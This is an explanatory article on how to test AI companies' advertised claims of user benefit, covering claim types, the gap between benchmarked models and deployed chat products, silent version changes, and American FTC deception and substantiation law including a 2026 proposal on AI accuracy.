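# Testing Marketing Claims of User Benefit Against the Behaviour of Deployed AI Models

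## Claims of benefit, and the product people actually use

A claim of user benefit is a company's statement that people who use its product end up better off, for example more productive, healthier, better taught or better informed. Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) assistants make many such claims, often about whole populations, such as all students or all speakers of a language. Most of these assistants run on a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text itself, so it can answer questions, summarise documents and hold a conversation.

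Testing a claim of benefit means working out what would have to be true of users' lives if the claim held, and then checking whether it is. In the United States, advertisers must have evidence for a factual claim before they make it, and regulators apply that rule to AI too. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer-protection agency, had brought 13 actions over deceptive AI claims by August 2026, according to Troutman's *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026), a law firm's review of the field.

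### Five kinds of claim

AI advertising mixes claims that need different kinds of proof. The simplest is a capability claim, which describes what a product can do. For example, Microsoft advertised that its office assistant, Copilot, can "synthesize and summarize large amounts of data". A demonstration can largely prove such a claim. In *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's self-regulatory body, accepted Microsoft's product demonstrations as reasonable support for this one. A capability claim can still fail if the feature is missing. Troutman recounts that in May 2026 Apple agreed to a proposed $250 million settlement with iPhone buyers who complained that it had advertised AI features before they were available.

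A performance claim is about how well or how often a product does something. Workado, which sells a detector of AI-written text, claimed "over 98 percent accuracy", according to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025). A figure like that needs to be tested on the kind of material customers will submit, under the conditions in which they will use the product. The law firm Katten describes a baby monitor sold as "AI-Powered". The monitor contained an AI chip, so the National Advertising Division found support for the label. But in internal testing, it was about 89% accurate at detecting laughter and 78% at detecting crying. Detection also worked only at certain distances and with the infant in the frame, so a parent who relied on it could have missed a crying child.

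A benefit claim is about the user rather than the product. Microsoft told businesses that after roughly six, ten and more than ten weeks with Copilot, "67%, 70%, and 75% of users say they are more productive". Its evidence was a survey of 885 business users about the gains they perceived. The National Advertising Division held that the survey showed perceived productivity and did not support the objective claim. A demonstration would not have supported that claim either, because a good summary may take its reader as much time to check as it saved in reading.

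A population claim states whom the product is for. Google (2026), in a brochure for schools, offers "AI-powered assistance for every educator and student", and Amira Learning's *Learn more about an AI tutor for every student* advertises a reading assistant in almost the same words. Read weakly, such lines mean that every student can have the product, which a price list and an access policy would settle. They could also make the stronger claim that every student gains from it, which would need results for the students least likely to gain. *New Gemini tools for students and educators* (Kirtikar, 2025) gives Google's wording at the launch of its education version as "designed to help every learner and educator". This falls between the two readings because it literally describes the designers' intentions. Buyers may take it to promise more, and advertising law counts such implied claims along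 with the stated ones.

Values claims, the last kind, are claims that a product shares or represents its users' outlook. HUMAIN (2025), a company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, launched its Arabic chat app by promising responses "grounded in our language, values, heritage and history". It said it had built the app for more than 400 million Arabic speakers and 2 billion Muslims. The newspaper Saudi Gazette described a platform that "finally reflects their language, values, and lived experience". Two billion people disagree about a great deal, so a tester has to know whose values "our" and "their" refer to before measuring anything. Gloo, which offers a Christian chat product, promises more narrowly that its answers follow the user's own profile and "selected faith alignment". A tester could check that by changing the selection and seeing whether the answers change with it.

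One announcement can contain several of these, plus puffery, which is praise too vague for anyone to treat as fact. HUMAIN's chief executive, for example, also called the potential "limitless". The claims have to be sorted before they are tested, because proof of one kind of claim does not prove another.

### Why benefit and population claims are the hardest to test

The running example is an invented advertisement: "Our assistant helps older adults decide when to see a doctor." This modest-sounding line makes claims about both a benefit and a population, but it leaves out three things a tester needs.

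As an outcome in people's lives, "helps decide" might mean that fewer people stay home with a stroke, that fewer make a needless trip with a cold, or only that people worry less. These outcomes can conflict. An assistant that sent everyone to the doctor would catch every stroke but cause many needless trips.

Testing a claim of benefit also requires a comparator, which is whatever users would have had without the product. For an older adult with a new pain, that could be a search engine, a nurse on the telephone, a daughter, or nothing. Suppose that 80 of every 100 users make the right decision with the assistant, and that 78 would have made it anyway. The benefit is two people in a hundred, and an advertiser who quotes the 80 is including the 78 who would have decided correctly without the product. The standard way to find out how users would have done without it is a randomised trial, which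 assigns people by chance to the product or the comparator. Random assignment tends to make the two groups similar in age, health, schooling and everything else, including what nobody thought to measure. If one group then does better by more than luck would explain, the product is the likely reason.

The claim also needs a defined population. "Older adults" could start at 60 or at 80, and could include everyone of that age, everyone with the app, or only those who open it when they feel ill. This choice can change the result a good deal. If the assistant improves decisions by ten points among the half who use it and does nothing for the other half, the average gain across the population is five points.

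Sal Khan founded Khan Academy, a nonprofit that offers online lessons and an AI tutor called Khanmigo. In *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, Khan concedes that the tutor's first version "did not change student learning as much as many of us hoped". He also reports that for students who engaged, it probed their reasoning and behaved like a human tutor. These statements can both be true, because the second covers only the students who engaged and describes the tutor's conduct more than their learning. Testing a promise made to every student means counting those who did not engage as well. Khan also cites gains in mathematics among pupils in Newark, New Jersey, who used Khan Academy. That sentence gives no comparison and concerns the whole learning platform, so it cannot show what the AI tutor added.

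Real outcomes are slow and expensive to collect, so most tests use a proxy, a measure that stands in for the benefit. For the invented assistant, a proxy might be the share of written cases in which it recommends the right level of care. The quality of a proxy depends on its construct validity, the degree to which it measures what its makers say it measures. A set of written cases may measure medical knowledge quite well, but it doesn't measure whether a man of 79 will mention his numb hand when he thinks the trouble is his back, or whether he will act on the advice.

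Several kinds of evidence could bear on the invented claim, and each would answer a different question:

| Evidence | What it would show about the claim |
|---|---|
| Benchmark (a fixed set of questions with an answer key) | Whether the model picks the right level of care in written cases |
| User study | Whether older adults decide better on test cases with the assistant than with the comparator |
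| Satisfaction survey | Whether users feel that it helped them |
| Field deployment | Whether late and needless visits change once people have it at home |
| Value survey | Whether its answers about risk, trouble and independence resemble those that older adults give |
| Outside test | Whether the product on sale gives sound advice when someone independent of the company tries it |

Only the user study and the field deployment observe older adults making decisions, and both need a comparator to show a benefit. Another limitation of the benchmark is that it usually tests something other than the product.

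### The model and the deployed system

Benchmarks usually test a model, but people use a system that contains one. Under *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act, models are essential components of AI systems but "do not constitute AI systems on their own"; they become systems when a company adds further parts, such as a user interface. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) found that much of the literature blurs this boundary. They proposed defining the model as the trained parameters (the numbers set by training) and their architecture, and the system as the model plus everything else, including the interface. In a Chinese case they describe, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because parts they had added had led the model to produce the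 material.

The relevant system for testing an advertisement is the deployed one, meaning the model as users meet it, with its version, hidden instructions, interface, filters and settings. But researchers mostly reach models through an application programming interface (API), which lets software send text to a model and get text back without the consumer product in between.

Between March and May 2026, Wang, Baumann and colleagues measured how scores differ between the API and the chat product in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026). They sent identical questions from nine benchmarks to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, five times through each route, and averaged the results. They switched off memory and web search where they could, and sent each question to the API and the chat product within seconds of each other. All seven models did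 worse in the chat product, by an average of 3.4 percentage points. Some gaps on individual tests were much larger. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points lower in the chat product on a test of flattery, which checks whether a model sides with a person in both of two opposite versions of the same quarrel. The ranking of models also changed on a common-sense reasoning test, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Haiku by five points through the API but scored slightly below it in the chat product.

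Wang and colleagues tried to make the API behave like the product by giving it publicly circulated copies of the companies' hidden instructions, but the typical accuracy gap, counting differences in either direction, only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. Companies do not generally reveal which model a product uses, so the researchers could not confirm that the API and the product ran the same one. Some of the gap may therefore come from different models rather than from the layers around a single model. The cause matters little to a buyer, because in either case the published score was measured on something other than the product they use.

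One name may also cover more than one product. Microsoft uses the name Copilot both for an assistant in Word that can create a document and for a chat window that only produces text for the user to copy across. The National Advertising Division concluded that customers would not necessarily understand the difference. Google's *Gemini is your AI assistant for education* tells schools that the company uses "various models at hand for specific tasks". The brochure that promises assistance for every student lists ten in-depth research reports a month on the free plan and twenty a day on the paid one, for adults only, while under-18s get a separate experience with content guardrails. A good result from an adult's paid account is therefore weak evidence of how well the product works for a fourteen-year-old on the free plan.

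### One name, several versions

Deployed systems also change over time, sometimes without notice. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked assistants to rate, from 0 to 100, the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim that mainstream biologists reject. Around the end of October 2025, the web version of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave ratings from 10 to 92. About a week later, it gave 70 to 75 every time. xAI had documented no change of version, and the average through the API was 24.8 on both occasions, so a researcher who tested only the API would have missed the change. One statement is too little to judge Grok by in general, but a shift that large is hard to attribute to chance.

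*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) records a subtler case. Its researchers asked Anthropic's Claude models every day when their knowledge ended. Sonnet 5 usually answered January 2026, but on six days in September it answered August. Models are unreliable about their own knowledge cutoffs, but on those days Sonnet's comments were also about 16% longer and it scored proposed reforms lower, which suggests that a different model or configuration was running under the same name. Ordinary users had no way to notice this except by asking the model.

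An announced upgrade can also cause problems, because a version that is better overall can be worse at particular things. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured this by having models judge whether a document is relevant to a search query. With one standard prompt, Meta's Llama 3.1 got wrong 6.7% of the judgements that Llama 3 had got right. Llama 3 got wrong 21.8% of the judgements that Llama 3.1 got right, so the newer version was better overall. If the invented health assistant improved in the same way, its average performance could rise while it began to miss some warning sign that it used to catch.

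When a product changes, earlier evidence about it becomes weaker, whether favourable or unfavourable. Khan stresses that the disappointing remark was about the first Khanmigo, and that the tutor now prompts students to explain their thinking instead of waiting for them to ask for help. That is a fair reply to anyone who uses the old result against the new product. By the same reasoning, a company cannot use a trial of last year's version to advertise today's unless it can show that the parts that produced the benefit are still there. Outsiders can rarely check this. *Silent Updates* (2026) offers a checklist for providers that includes the two facts outsiders would need most: which model version runs in the chatbot, and whether the company repeats its safety evaluation when that version changes.

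## What an advertisement is taken to promise

After identifying the product on sale, a tester must work out what its advertisement promised. In American law, this depends on how the audience understands the advertisement, regardless of what the advertiser intended. The FTC set out its test in its policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983) and applies the same test to AI products today. It will find deception if an advertisement contains a representation or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do.

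### The deception test

The test starts with what the advertisement represents. Express claims are easy to interpret because the advertisement states them directly. An implied claim is an unstated message that reasonable consumers take from an advertisement. To find one, the FTC looks at the wording, the pictures and the placement of phrases next to each other. It judges the advertisement's overall message, or net impression, by examining "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately".

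The invented advertisement states only that "our assistant helps older adults decide when to see a doctor". Depending on what surrounds that line, a reader might also infer any of three separate claims: that people decide better with the assistant than without it, that doctors have tested it, or that it is safe to ask the assistant instead of phoning a nurse.

Leaving something out can also mislead. If the company had tried the assistant only on people in their thirties and not said so, older readers could be left with a false belief. But companies do not have to disclose everything that consumers might like to know. An omission is deceptive when the rest of the advertisement would mislead without the missing fact.

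The next part of the test is how reasonable consumers would understand the advertisement. Advertisers are not liable for every odd misunderstanding, such as the FTC's example of a person who believes that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But if reasonable people take two meanings from an advertisement and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. A company therefore cannot defend a line like "designed to help every learner" merely by pointing to its weaker, literal meaning. When an advertisement targets a particular group, such as the elderly or the terminally ill, the FTC asks how an ordinary member of that group would understand it.

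The FTC generally leaves puffery alone because ordinary consumers do not take it seriously. "A friend in your pocket" would probably count as puffery, but the claims around a phrase can affect how consumers understand it. One company called its television antenna an "electronic miracle" and later argued that this was puffery. The FTC disagreed because the phrase, alongside the company's other exaggerated claims, made people more likely to believe that the antenna was better than its rivals.

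Materiality is usually the easiest part to establish. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims that significantly involve health or safety are material, so a claim about when to see a doctor would need no further evidence of materiality. The FTC also does not have to prove that anyone was injured (Fair, 2019).

Companies often try to limit a promise with a disclaimer. This may fail if the disclaimer is in fine print, or if it corrects a false headline in the text below, since many readers look only at the headline. A later correction may not help either, because the deceptive advertisement has already attracted the customer. Suppose the invented advertisement ended with "Not medical advice. For information only." Readers could hardly reconcile that with a headline about deciding when to see a doctor, and many would go by the headline. A disclaimer would be more likely to work if it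 said plainly, beside the headline, that the company had tested the assistant only on people aged 60 to 75, because this narrows the promise without contradicting it.

### How a survey establishes the message

The FTC can often find an implied claim just by reading the advertisement. When it can't, it requires outside evidence that reasonable consumers infer the claim. This evidence is usually a consumer perception survey, which measures what people think an advertisement means, not whether the claim is true.

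Survey respondents have to come from the advertisement's audience. For the health assistant, that means older adults who might use such a product, and perhaps also the sons and daughters who might buy it for them. The researcher then randomly assigns each respondent to see either the real advertisement or a control version that lacks only the suspect wording.

A survey asks open questions first, such as "What, if anything, does this advertisement tell you about the product?", and then closed questions with a choice of answers. If a closed question came first, it would suggest a possible message, which people may then repeat in their own words when they answer an open one. A fair closed question also lets people answer that the advertisement does not address the point, or that they don't know.

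Suppose that 400 people aged 65 and over take part, 200 in each group. In the control version, the suspect line becomes "Our assistant answers questions about health." The closed questions produce these invented results:

| Message that people say the advertisement conveys | Real version | Control version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who use the assistant make better decisions about seeing a doctor | 56% | 22% | 34 points |
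| Doctors have tested the assistant | 30% | 26% | 4 points |

The 22% in the control group never saw the suspect line. They may have been guessing, agreeing with whatever the question suggested, or relying on what they already believed about health apps. People in the other group presumably did the same, so the researcher subtracts the 22% from the 56% and attributes the remaining 34 points to the line. With groups of this size, the margin of error on each difference is about nine points either way, so the 4-point difference could easily be chance, while the 34-point difference is very unlikely to be.

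A control can also hide a message if it shares the feature that conveys it. Suppose that both versions showed a woman in a white coat. The picture might be why about a quarter of each group thought that doctors had tested the assistant, and the subtraction would remove its effect along with the guessing. The survey would then show that the wording did not convey this message, but the advertisement as a whole still might. To test the picture, the researcher would need another control without it.

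No fixed percentage separates a misleading advertisement from an acceptable one. In a 1973 case about Firestone tyres, a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding of deception after a survey put the share of people misled at about 15%. By that standard, 34 points is more than enough, and the company would have to support the claim that its users make better decisions with the assistant than they would without it.

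### The Gemini video and "available now"

The National Advertising Division interprets advertisements much as the FTC does. It cannot fine anyone, but it recommends changes and can refer companies to the FTC if they refuse.

In 2024 the US National Advertising Division reviewed a video that Google had released the previous December to promote Gemini, its new AI model. In the video, a person draws, moves objects about and talks, and Gemini appears to watch and reply aloud almost at once. Google had actually given the model still images and typed prompts. A note with the video disclosed that Google had cut the delays and shortened the answers, but a viewer could read it and still believe that Gemini was following live video and speech. Google stopped promoting the video, and the review closed without a ruling on what viewers had understood. The answers came from Gemini, so the possible deception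 lay in how the user appeared to get them. Demonstrations carry a particular risk of this because viewers tend to assume that they are seeing the product as they would use it.

Apple advertised Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, as "available now" on its iPhone 16 page, above a list of individual features. In April 2025 the National Advertising Division found that this reasonably conveyed that the listed features were available when the phone went on sale. Apple had released them in stages over the following months, and had delayed a more capable version of its voice assistant, Siri, even longer. Apple did disclose that some features would come later, but the division found the disclosures neither clear enough nor close enough to the claim. Apple disagreed with part of the decision but said it would follow the division's recommendations.

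Apple's proposed $250 million settlement with iPhone buyers came the following year. It is not a finding that Apple deceived anyone, but it shows how expensive a dispute over a two-word claim can become. Once the meaning of "available now" was clear, anyone could check the claim against the release dates.

### The FTC's 2026 proposal on accuracy

Each case was about a particular piece of advertising. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which the agency proposed on 1 July, goes much further and treats the way companies market AI in general as an implied promise about their systems' objectives.

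The FTC (2026) says the proposal follows a directive from President Trump to address state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs of AI models". The two sitting commissioners, both Republicans, voted for the proposal. The law firm BCLP (2026) notes that a policy statement is normally the least binding form of guidance an agency can give. The proposed statement would create no new duties, but companies would know how the FTC intends to apply the deception test.

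According to the trade publication PPC Land (2026), the FTC begins its argument with advertising, citing Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". It reasons that such marketing leads consumers to expect the best answer a system can give within its technical and resource limits. It adds that people seldom check the answers, citing a figure of over 90% from a Forbes column about Anthropic's research. The FTC concludes that a company is likely to deceive consumers if it steers its system towards another objective without telling them.

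The FTC's leading example is a developer that secretly trains a model to correct what it sees as "historical injustices" in the facts. The developer's motive makes no difference, and the law firm Reed Smith (2026) reports that the FTC also mentions profit, a wish to shape public opinion and compliance with state law. Suppose a hospital chain owned the invented health assistant and had trained it to recommend an appointment in doubtful cases because appointments bring in money. Users would assume the advice reflected medical caution. By the FTC's reasoning, the chain would be deceiving them, and this application of the proposal seems hard to dispute.

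Ordinary hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of their technical limits, are exempt. But a company could still be liable for misrepresenting how often they happen, according to another law firm's analysis, Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026).

Companies could also pursue other objectives openly. The advertising law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) explains that disclosure would have to be more prominent and persistent the further a system departs from what users expect. A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough.

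Much of the proposal concerns Colorado, whose revised AI law takes effect in January 2027. The FTC fears that companies will alter accurate answers to avoid liability for discriminatory outcomes. It argues that doing so without telling users would still be deceptive, and that federal law overrides any state law that requires such deception. As PPC Land points out, no court has tested that theory. Arnold & Porter suggest that states could reply that a company can follow anti-discrimination rules and tell its users that it does.

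### What critics and supporters say

The FTC received more than 300 comments, most of them critical, according to CyberScoop's news report *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias*. A common technical objection is that there is no neutral model for a developer to depart from. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three advocacy groups that commented jointly, explain that initial training gives a model the statistical patterns of language. Developers then train it further, partly on people's judgements of which answers are better, before it becomes a useful assistant. Every usable product is therefore the result of steering. This objection rules out any test that compares a product with an untouched original, but it is weaker against a test that compares the product with what its maker told customers. The hospital chain would fail that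 second test whatever the model was like before.

There may also be no agreed "best" answer to measure against. In *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), the law firm ZwillGen asked three assistants to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. All three named Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT's other choice was Albert Einstein, while Claude and Gemini chose Henry Ford. None of these answers is wrong. The problem is smaller in some fields. Public Knowledge and its co-authors accept that accuracy is easy to understand in medical diagnosis, where there are known correct answers. Doctors could often agree on how urgently a written case needs attention, so the health assistant's answers would be easier to judge for accuracy than a chatbot's view of history.

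ZwillGen also finds a weakness in the exemption for hallucinations. Developers decide how readily a model should guess rather than admit that it doesn't know. A high rate of invented answers is therefore partly a design choice, and the FTC says it wants to police deliberate design choices.

Critics also reject the idea that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. ZwillGen gives the example of facial recognition. Early systems, trained mostly on white men's faces, did worse on women and people with darker skin, and correcting this made them more accurate overall. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center similarly accuses the FTC of treating any attempt to address bias as a loss of accuracy. The facial recognition case shows that reducing bias can improve accuracy, but not that it always will. A developer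 could still replace a correct answer with a false one to make groups look equal. Two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and Michael Lawler, took roughly this position in their comment, writing that companies must not falsify facts in the name of fairness but must prevent discrimination.

The constitutional objection is that the government would be judging speech. Public Knowledge and its co-authors compare the proposal to a rule requiring newspapers to carry a warning if an agency thinks they have put ideology before accuracy. They cite the Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), which protected social media platforms' choices about what to display, and argue that the FTC's examples single out one side of a political debate. CyberScoop's reporting gives that last point some support. Anthropic, which has clashed with the administration, appears more than half a dozen times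 in the footnotes. The FTC cites an advertisement for Grok but does not mention Elon Musk's interventions in Grok's answers.

Arnold & Porter expect the FTC to reply that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. The advocacy groups accept that the FTC may police marketing claims. The strength of a future case therefore depends largely on whether it is really about an advertisement. The FTC could bring an ordinary case against a company that advertised its assistant as free of commercial influence and then sold placement in the answers. A case would be much more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge if it relied on a general promise of accuracy and on an official's view of which answers were ideological.

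Supporters say that the promise is real and that users have a right to know when a company breaks it. America First Legal, a conservative group that urged the FTC to adopt the policy in full, argues that models from OpenAI and Anthropic present liberal values as neutral truth, which it says a reasonable consumer would not expect from a product advertised as useful and reliable. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) agrees that people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know when its designers gave it objectives materially different from those they would expect, but he objects to other parts of the proposal.

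Both sides make claims about what consumers expect, and those claims need evidence. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, complains that the FTC does not identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer. Spence Purnell and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, doubt that the agency could prove deception when most assistants already carry disclosures about their outputs. A perception survey could test these claims by showing people real advertisements for an assistant, with its usual disclosures, and asking what they think the assistant aims to do when accuracy conflicts with fairness, safety or its owner's profits. Researchers would need a control here too, because people may expect accuracy from any computer program, regardless of the advertisement.

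Comments on the proposed statement closed on 31 July 2026. The Federal Register still listed it as proposed at the end of August, and no final version appears to have followed by early December. ZwillGen argues that the FTC does not need a final version, because it can already ask what a company claims about its system and whether the company has evidence for the claim.

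## How much evidence advertising law requires

Under American law, a company that promises older adults better decisions needs evidence for the promise, known as substantiation. Legal rules cover when the company must have this evidence and how much it needs.

### Evidence before the advertisement

The FTC's (1984) policy statement on advertising substantiation requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before they publish it. The FTC reasons that a company that states a fact about its product also implies that it has good grounds for doing so. Buyers would rely on the claim less if they knew the company was guessing, so the company misleads them about its grounds even if the guess turns out to be right.

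The rule dates from a 1972 case about a Pfizer treatment for minor burns and sunburn. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a 1973 Duke Law Journal article, stresses the FTC's warning that an unsupported claim would break the law even if it was true.

Suppose the company behind the invented health assistant starts advertising in January with only its engineers' confidence as evidence. It runs a good trial in the spring and learns in June that older adults do make better decisions with the assistant. The advertising from January to June was still unlawful, even though the claim was true, because the company did not yet have the evidence to support it.

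The June result could help the company, but only at the FTC's discretion. The agency might decide that a case about a true claim is a poor use of its resources, or it might impose a narrower order if it won. Later evidence can also show that an apparent weakness in a company's earlier evidence made no practical difference, but this company had no earlier evidence, and a new trial cannot take its place. The date of the evidence matters only when the charge is lack of substantiation, since evidence from any date is relevant to a charge that a claim is false.

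A company may therefore launch a product and study its users afterwards, but it should not advertise the benefit until it has the results.

### Advertisements that state their proof

How much evidence a company needs for a claim depends partly on whether its advertisement says how much it has. If the advertisement says "tests prove" or "studies show", the company needs at least the proof it has advertised. Otherwise it needs a reasonable basis for the claim, and the FTC decides case by case what counts as reasonable.

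Lawyers call the first sort an establishment claim and the second an efficacy claim. Judge Srinivasan (2015) explained the difference in *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC*, a federal appeals court's review of a juice company's health advertising. If an establishment claim names specific evidence, such as "a trial of 500 people over 70", the company must have that evidence. If the claim is vaguer, such as "medically proven" or a picture that suggests scientific backing, the company needs evidence that would convince scientists in the field.

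The FTC staff's 2022 *Health Products Compliance Guidance* gives the example of a sports drink advertised as having a "clinically tested ingredient" for endurance. Readers would take this to mean that the test found a benefit and that the drink provides it. By the same reasoning, a health assistant advertised as "tested by doctors" would need to have passed those tests.

An advertiser may need more than the evidence cited in its ad. Microsoft had the survey it cited for its Copilot productivity line, but the line also conveyed a claim that the survey could not support.

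### The six Pfizer factors

The FTC decides what counts as a reasonable basis by weighing six factors, which lawyers call the Pfizer factors after the 1972 case. They can produce very different answers for two claims about AI assistants:

| Factor | "Drafts email faster" | "Helps older adults decide when to see a doctor" |
|---|---|---|
| Type of claim | Users can time themselves | Users often never learn whether they decided well |
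| Type of product | Office software | A health-related app |
| Consequences of a false claim | Wasted time and a subscription fee | Late treatment for a stroke, or a needless trip |
| Benefits of a true claim | A few minutes saved each day | Earlier treatment and fewer needless trips |
| Cost of the evidence | Low, since a small timed study would do | Higher, since the study needs older adults and doctors to judge their decisions |
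| What experts would expect | Probably a timed comparison of finished emails | Probably a randomised trial among older adults |

Even the email claim needs careful testing. A draft that appears in three seconds may save no time if the user spends four minutes correcting it, so the company should time people until the email is ready to send and compare them with people writing similar emails unaided. If the claim is false, though, many customers will notice within a week and cancel.

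Users of the health assistant have no such protection. A woman who stays at home with chest pain and feels better the next day may conclude that the assistant was right, when she was just lucky. The FTC demands more evidence for claims that consumers cannot easily check, and still more for products that affect health. The potential harm also calls for more evidence, because someone who trusts bad advice may put off treatment.

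The benefits of a true claim and the cost of proving it can reduce the amount of evidence required. The FTC often weighs these together so that the cost of research does not keep valuable information from the public. But a company still needs some evidence, however expensive the research is. For the health assistant, the benefits might justify accepting one good trial instead of several, but they would hardly justify accepting no trials at all.

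The word "helps" would not make the advertisement acceptable either, because according to the guidance, "may" and "helps" are too vague to convey to readers that the evidence is limited.

### How the FTC ranks health evidence

The general standard for health claims is "competent and reliable scientific evidence", meaning research that experts have conducted objectively, using methods their profession accepts. The FTC staff's 2022 guidance applies this standard to supplements, medicines, devices and health apps. The guidance does not have the force of law, but it explains in detail how the staff judge different kinds of evidence.

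Randomised controlled trials in people are the strongest evidence, and the FTC generally expects them for claims of a health benefit. The FTC sets no minimum number of trials, though a second one by independent researchers strengthens the case for a claim.

Observational studies rank below trials because they follow people who chose for themselves whether to use a product, so they can find an association without showing what caused it. If people who use a health assistant see their doctors sooner, the reason may be that they already worry more about their health. The FTC accepts good observational evidence in place of a trial only when experts in the field also accept it and a trial is not feasible. Its example is a supplement for keeping good eyesight into old age, where a trial would take at least ten years. The makers of the health assistant could hardly rely on this exception, because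 a trial could measure people's decisions within weeks.

Animal and cell studies can support a claim but are not enough on their own. Customer surveys are never enough to establish health effects. The guidance describes a supplement seller who accurately reports that more than 75% of customers noticed better memory. Those customers might have noticed the same improvement after taking a sugar pill. A doctor's impressions of patients who used the product have the same weakness.

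Official health advice is no substitute for evidence about the product. In one of the guidance's examples, a brain-training company cites a medical institution's advice to keep the mind active. The advice is real, but it does not show that the company's program improves memory.

### Where benchmarks would fit

The guidance does not address AI benchmarks, so they can be placed in this ranking only by analogy. They most resemble laboratory work, such as a study of isolated cells, which can suggest how a product might work but leaves out the rest of the body. A benchmark of written medical cases can likewise suggest that a model might give good advice, but it does not include the person who has to describe the symptoms and act on the answer.

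In another example from its guidance, the FTC advises a sports-drink company to ask whether experts would want a test of the whole drink, since the other ingredients might change the result. A model is likewise one component of a deployed system, so a benchmark run on the model alone may not show how the system performs.

The nearest case is an advertisement for brain-training software that shows a man trying to remember where he left his keys and claims that the program is "clinically proven to improve memory". The company has a controlled study in which users improved significantly on three laboratory tasks, but all three tested working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time. Forgetting where the keys are is a different kind of failure, so the study does not support the advertisement. A benchmark that tests no people would presumably be even weaker evidence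 that a product benefits them.

The analogy is weaker for claims about the model's own performance, because customers of the health assistant pay partly for its answers to medical questions, whereas no customer is buying the cells in a laboratory dish. If the company claimed only that its assistant chose the right level of care in nine out of ten written cases, a benchmark run on the actual product could prove this directly.

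### What makes a trial good enough

Under the FTC's guidance, a trial needs a control group to count as sound, because people often improve without help. Some recover naturally, some respond to the attention, and some do better on a test because they have taken it before.

In one example, a company tests a protein shake for arthritis by randomly assigning 200 patients to drink the shake or a placebo for 90 days. The shake drinkers' symptoms improve significantly, but the placebo group improves too, and the difference between the groups is not statistically significant. The company then searches the data and finds that the shake beats the placebo in a small subgroup, the patients with the mildest arthritis. The FTC treats this finding as an idea for another trial, not as evidence for an advertisement, because anyone who examines enough subgroups will eventually find a difference by chance.

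For the same reason, researchers should choose their main outcomes in advance and report all of them. The guidance describes a brain-stimulation device that beats a sham treatment on one of eight measures of depression. If the device did nothing, and each measure independently had a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 34%. A company that reported only the successful measure would hide this risk and make a possible false positive look like a real benefit.

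The effect must also be large enough to matter. A huge trial might show beyond reasonable doubt that the health assistant improves one decision in every 200, but few buyers would think the advertisement had promised an effect that small.

The people in the trial should resemble the people the advertisement is aimed at. Under the guidance, evidence that a tea makes people with poor circulation to the brain more alert does not support selling it to healthy adults. A trial of the health assistant among 62-year-olds who are comfortable with smartphones would provide little evidence about its effects on 85-year-olds who are not. The company also cannot drop participants from the analysis because they stopped using the assistant. The FTC recommends analysing all participants in the groups to which they were randomly assigned.

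Ideally, neither participants nor researchers know who is getting the real treatment. This blinding is harder with AI than with pills because people can tell whether they are talking to a chatbot. The guidance allows for this and calls for as much blinding as possible. For instance, doctors could judge each participant's decision without knowing whether the participant had used the assistant.

### Who has to prove the claim

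In an American substantiation case, the advertiser has to produce the evidence it relied on, and the FTC then argues that that evidence was not enough. Xlear, which wants to advertise its nasal product as protection against COVID-19, challenged this arrangement in court, arguing that the law forbids deceptive claims, not unsubstantiated ones. According to a legal blog post, *challenge to FTC’s substantiation requirement isn’t yet ripe* (2026), Xlear also complained that the requirement shifts the burden of proof onto defendants.

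A federal judge in Utah dismissed Xlear's challenge to the FTC's substantiation standard for health claims as premature, since the FTC had no action pending against the company. Gordon, Rothermel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Xlear Challenge to FTC Health Claims Substantiation Standard Dismissed* that the ruling leaves the standard in place without deciding whether the FTC had the authority to adopt it. They expect a defendant to raise the argument again when the FTC next sues someone. The Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* reduced the deference courts give to agencies' readings of the law, so a future defendant may have a better chance than earlier ones did.

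A lack of proof does not always settle a case under American state law. New York's attorney general sued the makers of Prevagen, a memory supplement, over eight advertising statements. The law firm Mintz (2026) reports that the jury found no scientific support for any of them but judged only two materially misleading. The court banned all eight anyway, and the dispute went to a federal appeals court.

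Britain's CAP Code, the industry's code for non-broadcast advertising, requires marketers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them. The Advertising Standards Authority can treat a claim as misleading if that evidence is inadequate. The FTC's rule is similar, including on when advertisers must have the evidence.

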